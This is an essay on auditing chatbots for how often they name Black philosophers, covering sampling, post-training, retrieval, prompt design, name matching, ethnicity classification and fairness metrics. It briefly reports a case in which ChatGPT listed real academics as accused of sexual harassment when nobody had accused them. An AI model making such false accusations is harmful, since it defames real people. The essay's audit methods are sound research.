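Suppose a corpus mentions a hundred philosophers. Ten of them get 5% of the mentions each, and the other ninety split the remaining half equally, about 0.56% each. If 18 of those ninety belong to one group, that group gets 10% of the mentions. But if a model lists the ten most likely names, and more mentions make a name more likely, nobody from the group appears.

Chatbots usually draw each word at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities, which the program then rescales to add up to 100%. If each name were a single token and the model drew ten times independently, the group would fare as follows.

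| How the model chooses | Group's share of the names | Chance that ten draws include the group |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to mentions | 10% | 65% |
| In proportion to the square of mentions | 2% | 18% |
| The ten most likely names | 0% | 0% |

Many systems also discard the least likely options before drawing one, and Badhe and colleagues warn that this can remove correct but rare answers. A common rule keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to 90%. If each of the 18 names in the example were very slightly less likely than the other 72, this rule would remove all 18 and keep every other name. Real names are made of several tokens, and the cutoff applies to each token, so the rule would rarely separate the names this exactly.

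Names in real chatbot answers are at least as concentrated as in this invented corpus. In *One world, one opinion?*, Sofie Goethals and Lauren Rhue asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 for the greatest, most famous, most influential, most important and most impactful person in 15 roles. They asked each question five times in each of ten languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Chinese, for a total of 11,250 answers. In every role, one person appeared in more than two-thirds of the answers, a pattern they call the superstar effect.

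Plato appeared in 93% of the 750 answers about philosophers, Aristotle in 85%, and Socrates and Kant in about 69% each. Nietzsche, Descartes, Confucius, Sartre, Marx and Hegel completed the top ten. All ten are men, none is Black, and only Confucius came from outside Europe. The answers contained 152 different names, but these ten accounted for about three-quarters of the mentions.

The result is less surprising than it looks, because a question about the greatest or most famous philosopher should produce a narrower set of names than "Name 10 philosophers". Goethals and Rhue also had no human answers to compare with, and people might name Plato just as often. The counts contain some errors, too. For example, the table for computer scientists treats "Tim Berners" and "Lee" as two people.

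The same tendency can favour Black people where they are already prominent. Nelson Mandela appeared in 61% of the answers about leaders, second only to Gandhi, and Martin Luther King Jr. in 39%.

Questions in Urdu and Arabic produced more unusual names than questions in French or Spanish, and languages with similar vocabularies tended to produce similar answers. But a few names dominated in every language. Isaac Newton was the most common answer to questions about mathematicians in all ten.

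### What post-training might do to the names

Post-training could narrow the range of names further. In an invented example, 60% of raters prefer a list of ten famous philosophers and 40% prefer a more varied one. If training pushes a chatbot towards the answer most raters prefer, it will give the famous list almost every time, rather than 60% of the time. Badhe and colleagues describe research on this problem, which they call preference collapse. Its effect on lists of philosophers is still conjecture.

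Post-training could also widen the range, for example if developers reward varied answers or train a chatbot to offer several options. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. The researchers asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The models compared time to a river in 80.5% of the answers. However, 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those lists. Five of the models produced most of the lists.

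The style of an answer therefore measurably affects its range. Models probably learned in post-training to offer menus, but Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test that. Someone with access to an open model could give the same request to the versions from before and after post-training and compare the names. The earlier version may need a prompt written as the start of a list.

### When the chatbot searches first

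When web search is on, the chatbot turns the user's request into one or more search queries, a search engine ranks the matching pages, and the model reads text from some of them before it answers. If none of those pages mentions a philosopher, the model can name that philosopher only from what it learned in training.

Retrieval helps most with obscure subjects. Mallen and colleagues gave models the best-matching Wikipedia passage for each question. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and this help beat GPT-3 without it. For popular subjects, the extra passage sometimes led larger models to a wrong answer. But these questions named their subject, so the system could search for that name, whereas with "Name 10 philosophers" it can only search for philosophers in general.

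Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, studied this kind of open request, but for estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers. Four search-backed systems (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity Sonar Pro and Grok 4.5) each answered 120 questions five times, including questions like "Who is the best estate agent in Warsaw?" They named an individual in 25.8% of the 2,400 answers. This is a lower limit, because the program that detected names missed more than a third of the known names in a check. Grok named someone in 38.0% of its answers and Gemini in 9.3%.

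Answers that named a person cited about as many pages as answers that didn't, but the kinds of pages differed. Personal websites made up 3.5% of the citations in answers with a name and 0.9% in the rest. Trade directories made up 11.0% and 6.8%. Company pages made no difference. If philosophy works similarly, a personal website or an entry in a specialist encyclopedia might help more than a department's staff page.

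But the direction of cause is unclear, because a system may select a name first and then cite that person's website. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells services to improve people's visibility in AI answers, although the null result for company pages removed what the paper calls the company's cleanest sales argument.

Even with search, the systems named few people. Żatuchin compiled a list of 939 professionals from LinkedIn, and only 26 appeared in an answer. Ten people accounted for 80% of those appearances. The systems also named an individual in 36.7% of answers to English questions and 15.6% of answers to exact translations into the local language. There were only nine pairs of questions, so the difference could be chance.

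A chatbot may name Black philosophers who are not on the BlackList, so an auditor who finds no matches with the list cannot conclude that the chatbot named none. Nobody on the LinkedIn list appeared in any Polish answer, yet 31% of the Polish answers named someone. Shared names can also mislead an auditor. Some answers about car dealers in Warsaw cited dealerships in Warsaw, Indiana.

### Machine-written text and the next corpus

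Chatbot answers that end up in later corpora can increase the skew further. In the invented corpus above, the group had 10% of the mentions. If chatbot answers doubled the total number of mentions, and all the new ones were of the ten leading names, the group's share would fall to 5% and the leading names' share would rise from 50% to 75%, even though no page about the group had been deleted. A model trained on the new corpus might still answer direct questions about the group's members as well as before, but it would be even less likely to include them in a list.

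A more drastic possibility is model collapse, where each new model trains on the previous one's output and rare material gradually disappears. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, reproduces an example from Shumailov and colleagues in which a small model continues a passage about medieval churches. By the ninth round of retraining, the continuation is a list of jackrabbits in different colours. Developers don't normally train a model only on its predecessor's output, and Peterson cites work showing that adding human text can prevent the collapse under some conditions.

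Peterson's own model simulates people to test whether cheap AI answers could make a society forget rare knowledge even if people are free to look elsewhere. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 simulated people choose whether to learn from the full curve, learn more cheaply from AI, or not learn at all. The AI covers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the 100 most recent things that anyone learned. People earn more when they bring it closer to the truth, so they have a reason to seek out neglected ideas. They estimate the value of each source from recent rounds.

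Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and assumes that the existing public knowledge is all there is. Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. After nine generations the distance was 0.09 if AI cost as much as full learning, 0.22 if it cost 20% less and 0.40 if it cost half as much. Peterson says the 20% discount left public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth. The paper gives 3.2 times for the 50% discount, but its distances imply about 4.4.

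These numbers depend on the assumptions and are not a forecast. Without new generations, people lose some rare knowledge, but the loss doesn't keep growing. The damage shrinks if people learn faster which source is valuable, and there is hardly any if the AI covers ideas up to two standard deviations from the middle. It is believable that students take the existing record for the whole of philosophy, since Waugh and Dawson found so many thinkers whom their courses had left out. Researchers can measure how much of the range chatbots cut off.

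Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, made the largest attempt to measure how varied models' answers are. They had 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, write about 155 topics in response to 200 different prompts. Another model split the answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated each model's effective number of claims, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. This equals the number of different claims if all are equally common, and is lower if a few dominate. If we apply the same formula to names, the invented corpus of a hundred philosophers has an effective number of 60, while a chatbot that always gives the same ten names has 10.

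Diversity had risen over the three years in most model families, a better result than Peterson's model might suggest. But every system produced a narrower range of claims than the first 40 pages of a Google search. Larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones. Retrieval increased diversity, but more for topics about the United States than for those about some other countries. On topics tied to a country, what models had learned matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language.

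The measure counts different claims whether or not they are true, so a model could score higher by making things up. That might explain part of small models' advantage. A model could also make many different claims about Kant without mentioning anyone new. Wright and colleagues tested OpenAI's models only up to GPT-5, so the figures don't cover the newest systems.

In a 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues argued that models form an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because answers from 25 models to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to fall into just two groups, rivers and weavers. To check this more pessimistic result, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers that the original team had collected from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%, while the rest used many other comparisons.

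They also questioned how Jiang and colleagues had measured similarity. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20–32% still exceeded the score that the original paper had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs of the original answers exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Neither team collected human answers, and nobody knows how often people would choose a river.

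Goethals and Rhue found a pattern for philosophers that is close to one dominant answer with many rare alternatives. This matters for lesser-known thinkers because models already give the alternatives in their ordinary answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. An auditor who asks for ten philosophers only once will also probably see Plato and miss most of the names the chatbot gives occasionally.

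## Questioning the chatbot and identifying the people it names

Repeating "Name 10 philosophers" tests only unprompted mention. Other failures need other questions, and researchers have used at least five kinds.

| Way of asking | Example | Failure it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open list | Name ten philosophers | Black philosophers don't come up unprompted | The names depend on the wording and the length of the list |
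| Profile request | Who was Anton Wilhelm Amo? | The model doesn't recognize someone, or describes them wrongly | The user has already supplied the name |
| Forced comparison | Who was more original, Amo or Kant? | The model regularly ranks one group lower | The instruction to choose may create the preference |
| Open-ended story | Write a story about a philosophy professor | A group is missing among invented characters, or appears only in minor roles | The characters aren't real philosophers |
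| Substantive question | What makes a society just? | The answer leaves out thinkers who wrote about the subject | People disagree about who belongs in the answer |

### Lists and profiles

The wording of an open request affects how many people a chatbot names and which ones. In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue didn't specify how many people to name. Questions about the "greatest" person in a role produced 6.2 names per answer and 1,098 different names overall, while "most famous" produced 5.2 names per answer and 886 different names. English answers averaged 7.9 names and Arabic answers 4.1. A longer answer has more room for lesser-known people, so an auditor comparing wordings or languages should ask for a fixed number of names.

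The word "favourite" may matter even more. According to Steinbauer, the reason ChatGPT gave the reporters at The Times for choosing Hannah Arendt was that her work is still relevant to politics and the media. Arendt isn't among the ten names in Munro's screenshot. Asking for a favourite seems to invite a less obvious choice, but the wording may not fully explain the difference, because these are single answers from different versions of ChatGPT about three years apart.

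The structure of the questions can also change the result. Harvard Magazine's *Mapping ChatGPT’s knowledge universe* describes a 2023 project in which Kim Albrecht had GPT-3.5 list fields of knowledge, then subfields, then the key people in each. After 1,764 prompts, the most common name was Rachel Carson, the marine biologist, with 73 mentions. Aristotle came third with 52, and the Kenyan activist Wangari Maathai came fourth with 44, just ahead of Isaac Newton. Men still appeared three times as often as women. Albrecht warned that the structure of the prompts may have influenced which names appeared. Someone who matters in several small subfields can collect many mentions. An auditor who asks separately about logic, ethics, African philosophy and the philosophy of race will probably get more Black philosophers than one who asks a single general question. The results for each subfield should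 therefore be reported separately.

For a profile request, the auditor supplies a name and asks who the person is, what they wrote and what they argued. The auditor should include some invented names to measure how often the model makes up a biography. The auditor can also reverse the question and ask who wrote *The Racial Contract*. *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (2024) tested GPT models with questions of this kind, whose answer is one specific person, and scored the answers for accuracy and made-up information. A model that describes Mills well may still fail to name him as the book's author, since GPT-5 recalled facts less reliably when asked in this direction.

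A profile can be false even when the person is real. The blog post *ChatGPT has a sexual harassment problem* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2023) describes lists of academics whom ChatGPT presented as accused of harassment. Several had published on sexual ethics, but nobody had publicly accused them of anything. The blogger's colleague phrased the question slightly differently and got different names. An auditor who checked only whether these people existed would have missed the false accusations.

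### Forced comparisons

Kerche, Zook and Graham made the largest study of forced comparisons, *The silicon gaze*, published in January 2026. Between March and May 2025, they sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. A typical query asked whether Germany or Brazil was safer. With every query, they instructed the model to answer with only the name of a place and added, "You have to pick one." They compared countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods, using 311 kinds of comparison that ranged from safety to the quality of bread.

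They compared every pair of 197 countries in both orders, which took 38,612 queries for each kind of comparison. A country gained a point if the model chose it in both orders and lost a point if the model rejected it in both. In the ranking of where people are smarter, every African country except Tunisia and South Africa placed in the middle or lower, and Chad was last.

The instruction is there because chatbots avoid such judgments. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT an open question about which country is the best in the world, it listed several criteria and several countries. But the instruction may also create the preference it is supposed to reveal. Someone forced to say which of two strangers is cleverer will name one, even with no prior opinion. Kerche and colleagues accept that forcing a choice suppresses ambiguity and nuance, and that it may hide the effect of anti-bias measures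 that would benefit ordinary users.

The choices weren't arbitrary. Repeating a query produced the same answer 97% of the time, and about 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal, compared with about half expected to tie if the model had picked at random. But a stable preference can still be very weak. At a low temperature, a slight preference for Germany will produce "Germany" nearly every time. The choices were also sometimes inconsistent. A model could pick A over B and B over C, but then C over A, so the published rankings summarize many separate choices and needn't match any ranking stored in the model.

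The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* reports that ChatGPT systematically favours wealthier, Western regions. The study supports this for one model when it was forced to choose, but doesn't show how often people would see such rankings in ordinary conversation.

Pairing everyone on the BlackList with everyone on a comparison list of 158 other philosophers, in both orders, would take 49,928 queries for one question. Pairing people with similar citation counts or Wikipedia readership would be better, because otherwise the model may just be choosing the more famous name. The auditor should also run the same pairs with permission to answer "neither" or "I can't say". If the preference disappears, users would probably see it only when the model is told to choose.

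### Stories and substantive questions

Asking a model to write stories about invented people can reveal whom it leaves out. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 in late 2023. The prompts described Americans in everyday situations, such as a student who excels in science, and never mentioned race. Half also included a power difference, such as a star student helping a struggling one.

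Judging by first names, 71% to 84% of the characters in the neutral stories were White, compared with about 59% of the American population. Every minority group made up a smaller share of the characters than of the population. In 75,000 neutral stories about classrooms, the models used "Sarah" 11,699 times and "Jamal" nine times. When the prompt called for a star student and a struggling one, Jamal appeared 40 times as the star and 211 times as the struggling student. Amari, also a mostly Black name, was a big exception. It appeared 1,251 times as the star and twice as the struggling student, but almost all of these uses came from PaLM 2 repeating the name.

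Shieh and colleagues estimated characters' race from their names, using Florida voter records. If 74.9% of voters called Sarah are White, each Sarah counts as 0.749 of a White character. This is sensible for large totals, but even if every character were called Sarah, about a quarter would be counted as not White. The estimates can therefore include a small number of characters from a group that never appears in the stories. All five models are also old now.

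A substantive question comes closest to how people use chatbots, since a student is more likely to ask about justice than for a list. The best example for Black thinkers is the set of sixteen chatbot answers about development that McKenna and Tshuma collected. Besides the question about "developed" and "underdeveloped" countries, they asked how African countries can develop, what developing countries need, and how aid organizations should work in Africa. Only Claude mentioned Moyo, once, and only to show that people disagree about aid. No chatbot discussed Nyerere's Ujamaa when asked what developing countries need.

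The answers also left out ideas. None of the answers to the question about "developed" and "underdeveloped" countries explained the theory, associated with the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney, that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. This is arguably worse than leaving out a name, because answering the question required an explanation but no authors. An auditor should record ideas and names separately, since an answer can use Rodney's theory without crediting him, or name him without explaining it.

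McKenna and Tshuma collected only one answer per question from each of four chatbots. If each chatbot mentioned Fanon in 30% of its answers to a question, there would still be a 24% chance that none of the four answers mentioned him. A larger study could ask each question fifty times and count every thinker in the answers, including Western ones. Before collecting any answers, the researchers should ask several specialists, some of them working in Africa, whom a good answer would draw on. Otherwise they can always find someone important whom the chatbot left out.

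### Why location and list length matter so much

*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of how a request affects the names. The team asked 43 models to recommend scholars in biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology and sociology. Each prompt told the model that it was either a doctoral student looking for an advisor or a director looking for someone to hire, and placed it in Canada, Ecuador, Germany, Japan or South Africa. The prompts were in English, German or Spanish, and asked for one, five or ten junior or senior professors in a given subfield. The combinations made 2,160 prompts. The team ran each one ten times on each model, for 928,800 queries, and about 86% of the answers were usable.

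They then calculated how much of the variation in the results each part of the prompt explained. The stated location explained 24% of the variation in the names' ethnic diversity and 31% of the variation in the number of countries the scholars came from. List length explained more than 40% of the variation in how closely the scholars' publication and citation records matched those of the field, and 16% of the variation in the gender measure. The language of the prompt had a negligible effect on all these measures.

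The location in a prompt gives some indication of what the user wants. Someone in Japan who is looking for an advisor may well want one in Japan, and a model can draw on the names it associates with Japanese universities. Compared with prompts set in Germany, prompts set in Japan produced a share of local scholars about 18 percentage points higher, and prompts set in Ecuador produced a share about 30 points lower. The researchers scored a scholar from elsewhere as a factual error, although the prompt never asked for local people. A low score for Ecuador might mean that the models can name few Ecuadorian scholars, or that they treated the request as international.

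Translating the prompt, by contrast, did not change the request. The location was stated separately, so the language gave the model little new information about the user. All three languages are also European and have plenty of text online, so this isn't a good reason to leave Swahili or Yoruba out of an audit. Goethals and Rhue stated no location, so the language could indicate where the user was, and they got 918 different names in Urdu and 468 in French.

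Longer lists match a field's makeup better partly because of arithmetic. If half the scholars in a field are women, a list of one can't match the field, but a list of ten can include five women. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues point this out themselves, so the better match doesn't mean that the models chose more fairly. The share of scholars whose main field was the one requested also fell, by about 30 percentage points when the list grew from one name to five and by about 42 points when it grew to ten. A chatbot asked for thirty philosophers might start to include novelists and politicians, who could account for some of the extra diversity.

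The ethnic mix of the names differed more from that of the field when the prompt mentioned Ecuador or South Africa than when it mentioned Germany. The larger difference may not be a failing, because the comparison was with scholars in the whole database, and a good list of advisors for a student in South Africa should probably not have the same ethnic mix as a discipline worldwide.

Differences between models explained only a small part of the results on diversity and balance. The larger and more advanced models made fewer errors but didn't name a more representative set of people. The commercial models in the audit were versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The audit included no Claude model, and none of its six fields was philosophy, so someone would need to repeat the test before applying these results to current chatbots and philosophers.

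### A protocol for philosophers

The closest existing work to an audit of philosophers is still the set of 750 answers that Goethals and Rhue collected but didn't analyse by race. An auditor could adapt the methods above, starting with these settings.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Name ten philosophers"; the ten most influential philosophers; ten philosophers to read on justice; ten philosophers working today |
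| List length | 5, 10 and 30 |
| Language | English, French, Arabic and Swahili |
| Stated location | None, Germany and Nigeria |
| Web search | On and off |

Twenty runs of each of the 288 combinations would produce 5,760 answers per model. Results shouldn't be averaged across wordings, because each wording needs its own reference population.

Twenty runs are enough to see the common names but not the rare ones. If a chatbot names Mills in 5% of its answers, there is a 64% chance that he will appear at least once in twenty. It takes 59 answers to raise the chance to 95%. One compromise that limits the total number of runs is to run the plainest request sixty times and each variation twenty times.

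Every run should start in a new chat with memory turned off. *Cultural bias in language models* did this with GPT-5, asking for each "Top 10" list in ten separate chats. McKenna and Tshuma found by accident that ChatGPT's answers can depend on who is logged in. When they asked it to continue a story about "Sioux McKenna", it put the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna asked while logged in, the character became a higher education researcher in Makhanda, the South African town where McKenna works. A philosopher of race who audits a chatbot from a personal account might similarly be given more philosophers of race than other users would.

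Native speakers should check the translations, as they did for Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues. The auditor should run the versions with and without web search on the same day and save the pages the chatbot cites. If Amo appears only when search is on, those pages may explain why.

The record for each answer should include the date, the exact model version, the settings, and whether the answer came from the public app or the programming interface (API). The two can give different answers because the app may add its own instructions, memory and search. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recommends auditing each such configuration separately.

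They also recommend reporting the noise floor, which is how much the results vary when the question stays the same. An auditor can estimate it by splitting sixty answers to the same prompt into two random halves and comparing them. If Black philosophers make up 2% of the names in one half and 4% in the other, a two-point difference between English and French means very little. The auditor should also state the smallest difference the audit could reliably detect, so readers don't mistake a small study's failure to find a gap for evidence that there is none.

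In part of the pain study, the only apparent pattern came from a single name. This could easily happen with philosophers too. If Du Bois accounts for most mentions of Black philosophers in a chatbot's answers, the auditor should report the results with and without him.

### Matching names to real people

After collecting the answers, the auditor has to work out whom each name refers to. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues automated this by comparing the names with 6.7 million scholars in the database Semantic Scholar and with a second database, OpenAlex. For Semantic Scholar, the program first found people whose surnames began with the same two letters. It then accepted a match if the full names were similar enough and each part of the recommended name closely matched some part of the recorded name. In a hand check of 38 recommendations, about 95% of the program's matches were right, and it found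 about 95% of the recommended people who existed.

These rules would work less well for philosophers. The program wouldn't connect Amo with the Latin form of his name, because "Anton" and "Antonius" aren't similar enough to pass. It would never compare "ka'Nobuhlaluse" with "Nobuhlaluse", because they begin with different letters. When several people in OpenAlex had exactly the same name, the program chose the one with the most citations. It could therefore give a little-known Charles Mills the record of a famous one, which would make the chatbot's choices look more prominent than they were.

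The program also labelled anyone it couldn't find as "hallucinated", meaning that the model had made them up. Such databases mostly cover journals, so a philosopher who published books in Dakar may be missing from both. An auditor should look for the person in Wikidata, library catalogues, university websites and PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, and try other spellings of the name. If two people search and find nothing, it is safer to label the name "untraced" than "invented".

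The auditor should check that each person named exists and did philosophy, and that any book the chatbot attributes to them exists and is theirs. The harassment lists showed that checking existence alone isn't enough. It makes sense to count four groups separately: philosophers the chatbot described correctly, philosophers it described wrongly, real people who aren't philosophers, and people nobody can trace. This matters for representation because made-up African-sounding names can make a list look diverse. If a list of ten has two such names and no real Black philosophers, a program that guesses ethnicity from names might still count two.

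Extracting names from an answer can also introduce errors. Goethals and Rhue used a program that picks out personal names, and they note that such programs work better for Western names than for Arabic ones. Asking the chatbot for one name per line, with a birth year and a major work, makes the names easier to extract and check. It could also change which names the chatbot gives, so the auditor should run some requests without these instructions for comparison.

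### Deciding who is Black

Large audits usually guess ethnicity from names. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues used a program that assigns each name a probability of being White, Hispanic or Latino, Black or African American, or Asian. If no probability passed 50%, they tried a second program, trained on Florida voter records. If that also failed, they labelled the person "unknown". They call the result perceived ethnicity because it reflects what a stranger might assume from the name, not how the person identifies.

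People find the task hard too. Two annotators who saw only the names agreed on 64 out of 100. In 14 of the 36 disagreements, one chose White and the other chose Black.

A program that sees only names will probably label Angela Davis and Charles Mills White, because many white people have the same names. Suppose that 100 philosophers share a name, and 65 are white and 35 are Black. A program that picks the likelier label will label all 100 White, including the 35 Black philosophers. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of method undercounts Black authors and overcounts white ones.

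Fractional counting, which Shieh and colleagues used for their stories, avoids that error but can overcount. It would count each person in the example as 35% Black, but that percentage comes from Florida voters. Black people make up a much smaller share of American philosophers, so the total would probably be too high. The method also can't show whether a particular list includes a Black philosopher, because it doesn't classify individuals.

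Categories from the United States fit philosophers elsewhere even less well. American records contain few names like Paulin Hountondji's for programs to be trained on. Programs trained on these records may also classify Amílcar Cabral, who led the independence movement in Guinea-Bissau and Cape Verde, as Hispanic because his name is Portuguese. Amo's German first names could cause a similar error. No program can apply the BlackList's political definition of Blackness from a name alone, because the definition depends on other facts about the person.

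Names are still the right evidence for some questions. Fictional characters often have no identity to check beyond their names, and a researcher may want to know how diverse a list looks to a reader who has never heard of the people on it. But a roster based on self-description or reliable biographies is much better than names for testing whether a chatbot leaves out Black philosophers.

Researching each person by hand is practical. Classifiers are useful when there are millions of scholars to label, but Goethals and Rhue found only 152 different names in their 750 answers about philosophers. Two auditors could research that many in a few weeks. They should look up everyone the chatbot names, since the BlackList isn't complete, and record the source for each decision. The best source is the person's own statement, followed by a biography or a good reference work. Auditors shouldn't decide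 from a photograph or a surname. Modern racial categories don't fit some people, such as Augustine, so auditors should set a rule for these cases before seeing the results.

Some people will have no good source for their race, and leaving them out can distort the results. Biographers are more likely to mention that a philosopher is Black than that one is white, so the people without a source are probably mostly white. The auditor can report a range instead. If 8 of 100 people are Black, 80 are not, and 12 are unclear, the Black share is between 8% and 20%, and probably closer to 8%.

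The auditor needs to identify Black people in the reference population the same way as among the people the chatbot names. If the auditor uses biographies for the chatbot's names but a name classifier for the profession, the classifier will miss many of the profession's Black members, and the chatbot will look fairer than it is.

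## Calculating how far a group is under-represented

Once an auditor knows who is on a chatbot's list, they can calculate under-representation in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same list. In an invented example, Black philosophers make up 2% of the reference population, and a chatbot has named 100 philosophers, one of whom is Black.

### Measuring one list

The simplest measure is the group's share of the names, s = k/n, where k is the number of names from the group and n is the total number of names on the list. In the example, s is 1/100, or 1%. The representation ratio divides s by r, the group's share of the reference population. Here s/r = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, so the chatbot named half as many Black philosophers as a proportional list would contain.

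The parity score measures how closely the whole list matches the reference population, across all categories at once. If p is a category's share of the list and q is its share of the reference population, then

parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

where the sum runs over the categories. The part after the minus sign is the total variation distance. It equals the fraction of the names that would have to change category for the list to match the population. With two categories, Black and not Black, the example gives 1 − ½(|0.01 − 0.02| + |0.99 − 0.98|) = 0.99.

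The diversity score ignores the reference population and measures how evenly the names are spread over K categories:

diversity = −(Σ p log p) / log K

The negated sum is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when it is harder to guess the category of a name picked at random from the list. Dividing by log K gives a score from 0, when everyone belongs to one category, to 1, when all categories are equally common. The example scores about 0.08. *Whose Name Comes Up? II* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026), an audit of how models recommend physicists, uses these definitions of parity and diversity.

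| Black philosophers among the 100 names | Representation ratio | Parity score | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

If Black philosophers make up 2% of the population, a list with none of them has a parity score of 0.98, which looks excellent, and a list with twice the proportional number has the same score. With two categories, the parity score is 1 − |s − r|, so leaving a group out entirely lowers the score only by the group's share of the population. Leaving out all women would lower it to 0.5 if they made up half the population.

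*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), a study of computer-generated people, shows that no group's share can differ from its reference share by more than the total variation distance. A parity score of 0.98 therefore guarantees that every group built from the chosen categories is within two percentage points of its reference share. That is a strong guarantee for women, but a group with a reference share of only 2% could be missing entirely at the same score.

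Using more categories doesn't solve the problem. In the audit by Espín-Noboa and Méndez, the best parity score for ethnicity was 0.72, from two DeepSeek models. The 0.28 gap from full parity could come entirely from the balance between White and Asian physicists, so the score can't show whether the models left out Black physicists.

A low diversity score isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because a perfectly proportional list scores only 0.14. A list of 99 Black philosophers and one white philosopher would also score 0.08, the same as the original example.

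For a small group, the representation ratio is the most informative of these numbers, but one extra name can raise it from 0.5 to 1. The auditor should always report the counts beside it, because a ratio of 0 could come from a total of ten names or ten thousand.

None of these measures depends on where a name appears in the list, though a reader may never get to the hundredth. A rank-weighted share gives more weight to earlier names. One common weighting, borrowed from research on search engines, gives position i a weight of 1/log₂(i + 1), so the first name counts 1, the third 0.5 and the hundredth 0.15. The auditor adds up the weights of the group's names and divides by the total for the list, which is about 20.9 for 100 names. The rank-weighted share is 4.8% if the one Black philosopher comes first and 0.7% if that philosopher comes last.

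The weights are a guess about how people read, so the auditor should choose them before looking at the answers. Weighting by rank also makes sense only if the list is meant as a ranking. If a chatbot lists philosophers by date of birth, a rank-weighted share will mostly reflect that the ancient Greeks were born first.

### How list length changes the parity score

Longer lists tend to have higher parity even if the chatbot chooses fairly, because chance differences partly cancel out. Lists of names drawn at random from the reference population would have the following average parity scores.

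| Names in the list | Group that makes up 2% | Group that makes up 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A chatbot that gives 100 names could therefore look fairer than one that gives ten, even if both choose names in the same way. When Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested requests for diverse lists, they used only lists of 100 because measurements of this kind are unstable for shorter lists.

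Short lists cause a worse problem for small groups. If the reference share is 2%, a list of ten names gets a parity score of 0.98 with no Black philosophers and 0.92 with one, because 10% is further from 2% than 0% is. For any list shorter than 25 names, leaving the group out gives a higher score than including one member.

This matters because auditors often calculate parity for each list and then average the scores, as Espín-Noboa and Méndez did. One chatbot might include a Black philosopher in every fifth list of ten, which is exactly 2% of its names, while another never includes one. The first averages 0.968 and the second 0.98, so the chatbot that always omits Black philosophers gets the higher score. If the auditor pools all the names before calculating parity, the first chatbot scores 1.00 and the second still scores 0.98, which at least puts them in the right order.

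Longer lists don't always score higher, because real chatbots don't draw names at random. A longer list reduces the effect of chance but can't remove a consistent preference for certain people. In the audit by Espín-Noboa and Méndez, average parity was 0.72 for the five most influential physicists and 0.69 for the top hundred.

### Why repeated answers are not independent

A single list is weak evidence of under-representation. If the 100 names in the example were independent draws from a population that is 2% Black, 13% of such lists would include no Black philosophers and another 27% would include exactly one. A ratio of 0.5 or lower would therefore occur in 40% of lists drawn without bias.

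Asking a chatbot again may not help, because it may repeat the same names. Jaccard similarity measures how much two lists overlap. It is the number of names that appear in both lists divided by the number of different names across the two, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. It is 0 if the lists share no names and 1 if they contain the same names. If two lists of 100 names share 80, they contain 120 different names, so their similarity is 80/120, or about 0.67.

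Two lists can overlap almost completely even when one of them leaves out a small group. If the second answer replaces the only Black philosopher with someone else and keeps the other 99 names, the similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, but the representation ratio drops from 0.5 to 0.

The average similarity also depends on which answers the auditor compares. Suppose a chatbot gives one list 31 times and then, after an update, a completely different list 31 times. Comparing each answer only with the one before it gives an average of 0.98, because only one of the 61 comparisons is between different lists. Comparing every pair gives 0.49. Espín-Noboa and Méndez compared consecutive answers, which could hide such a change.

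When answers overlap heavily, counting every name as independent evidence makes the results look far too certain. Suppose an auditor writes twenty paraphrases of "Name 100 philosophers" and sends each ten times. The 200 answers contain 20,000 names, of which 200, or 1%, belong to Black philosophers. If the names were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.86% to 1.14%, which seems to rule out the reference share of 2%.

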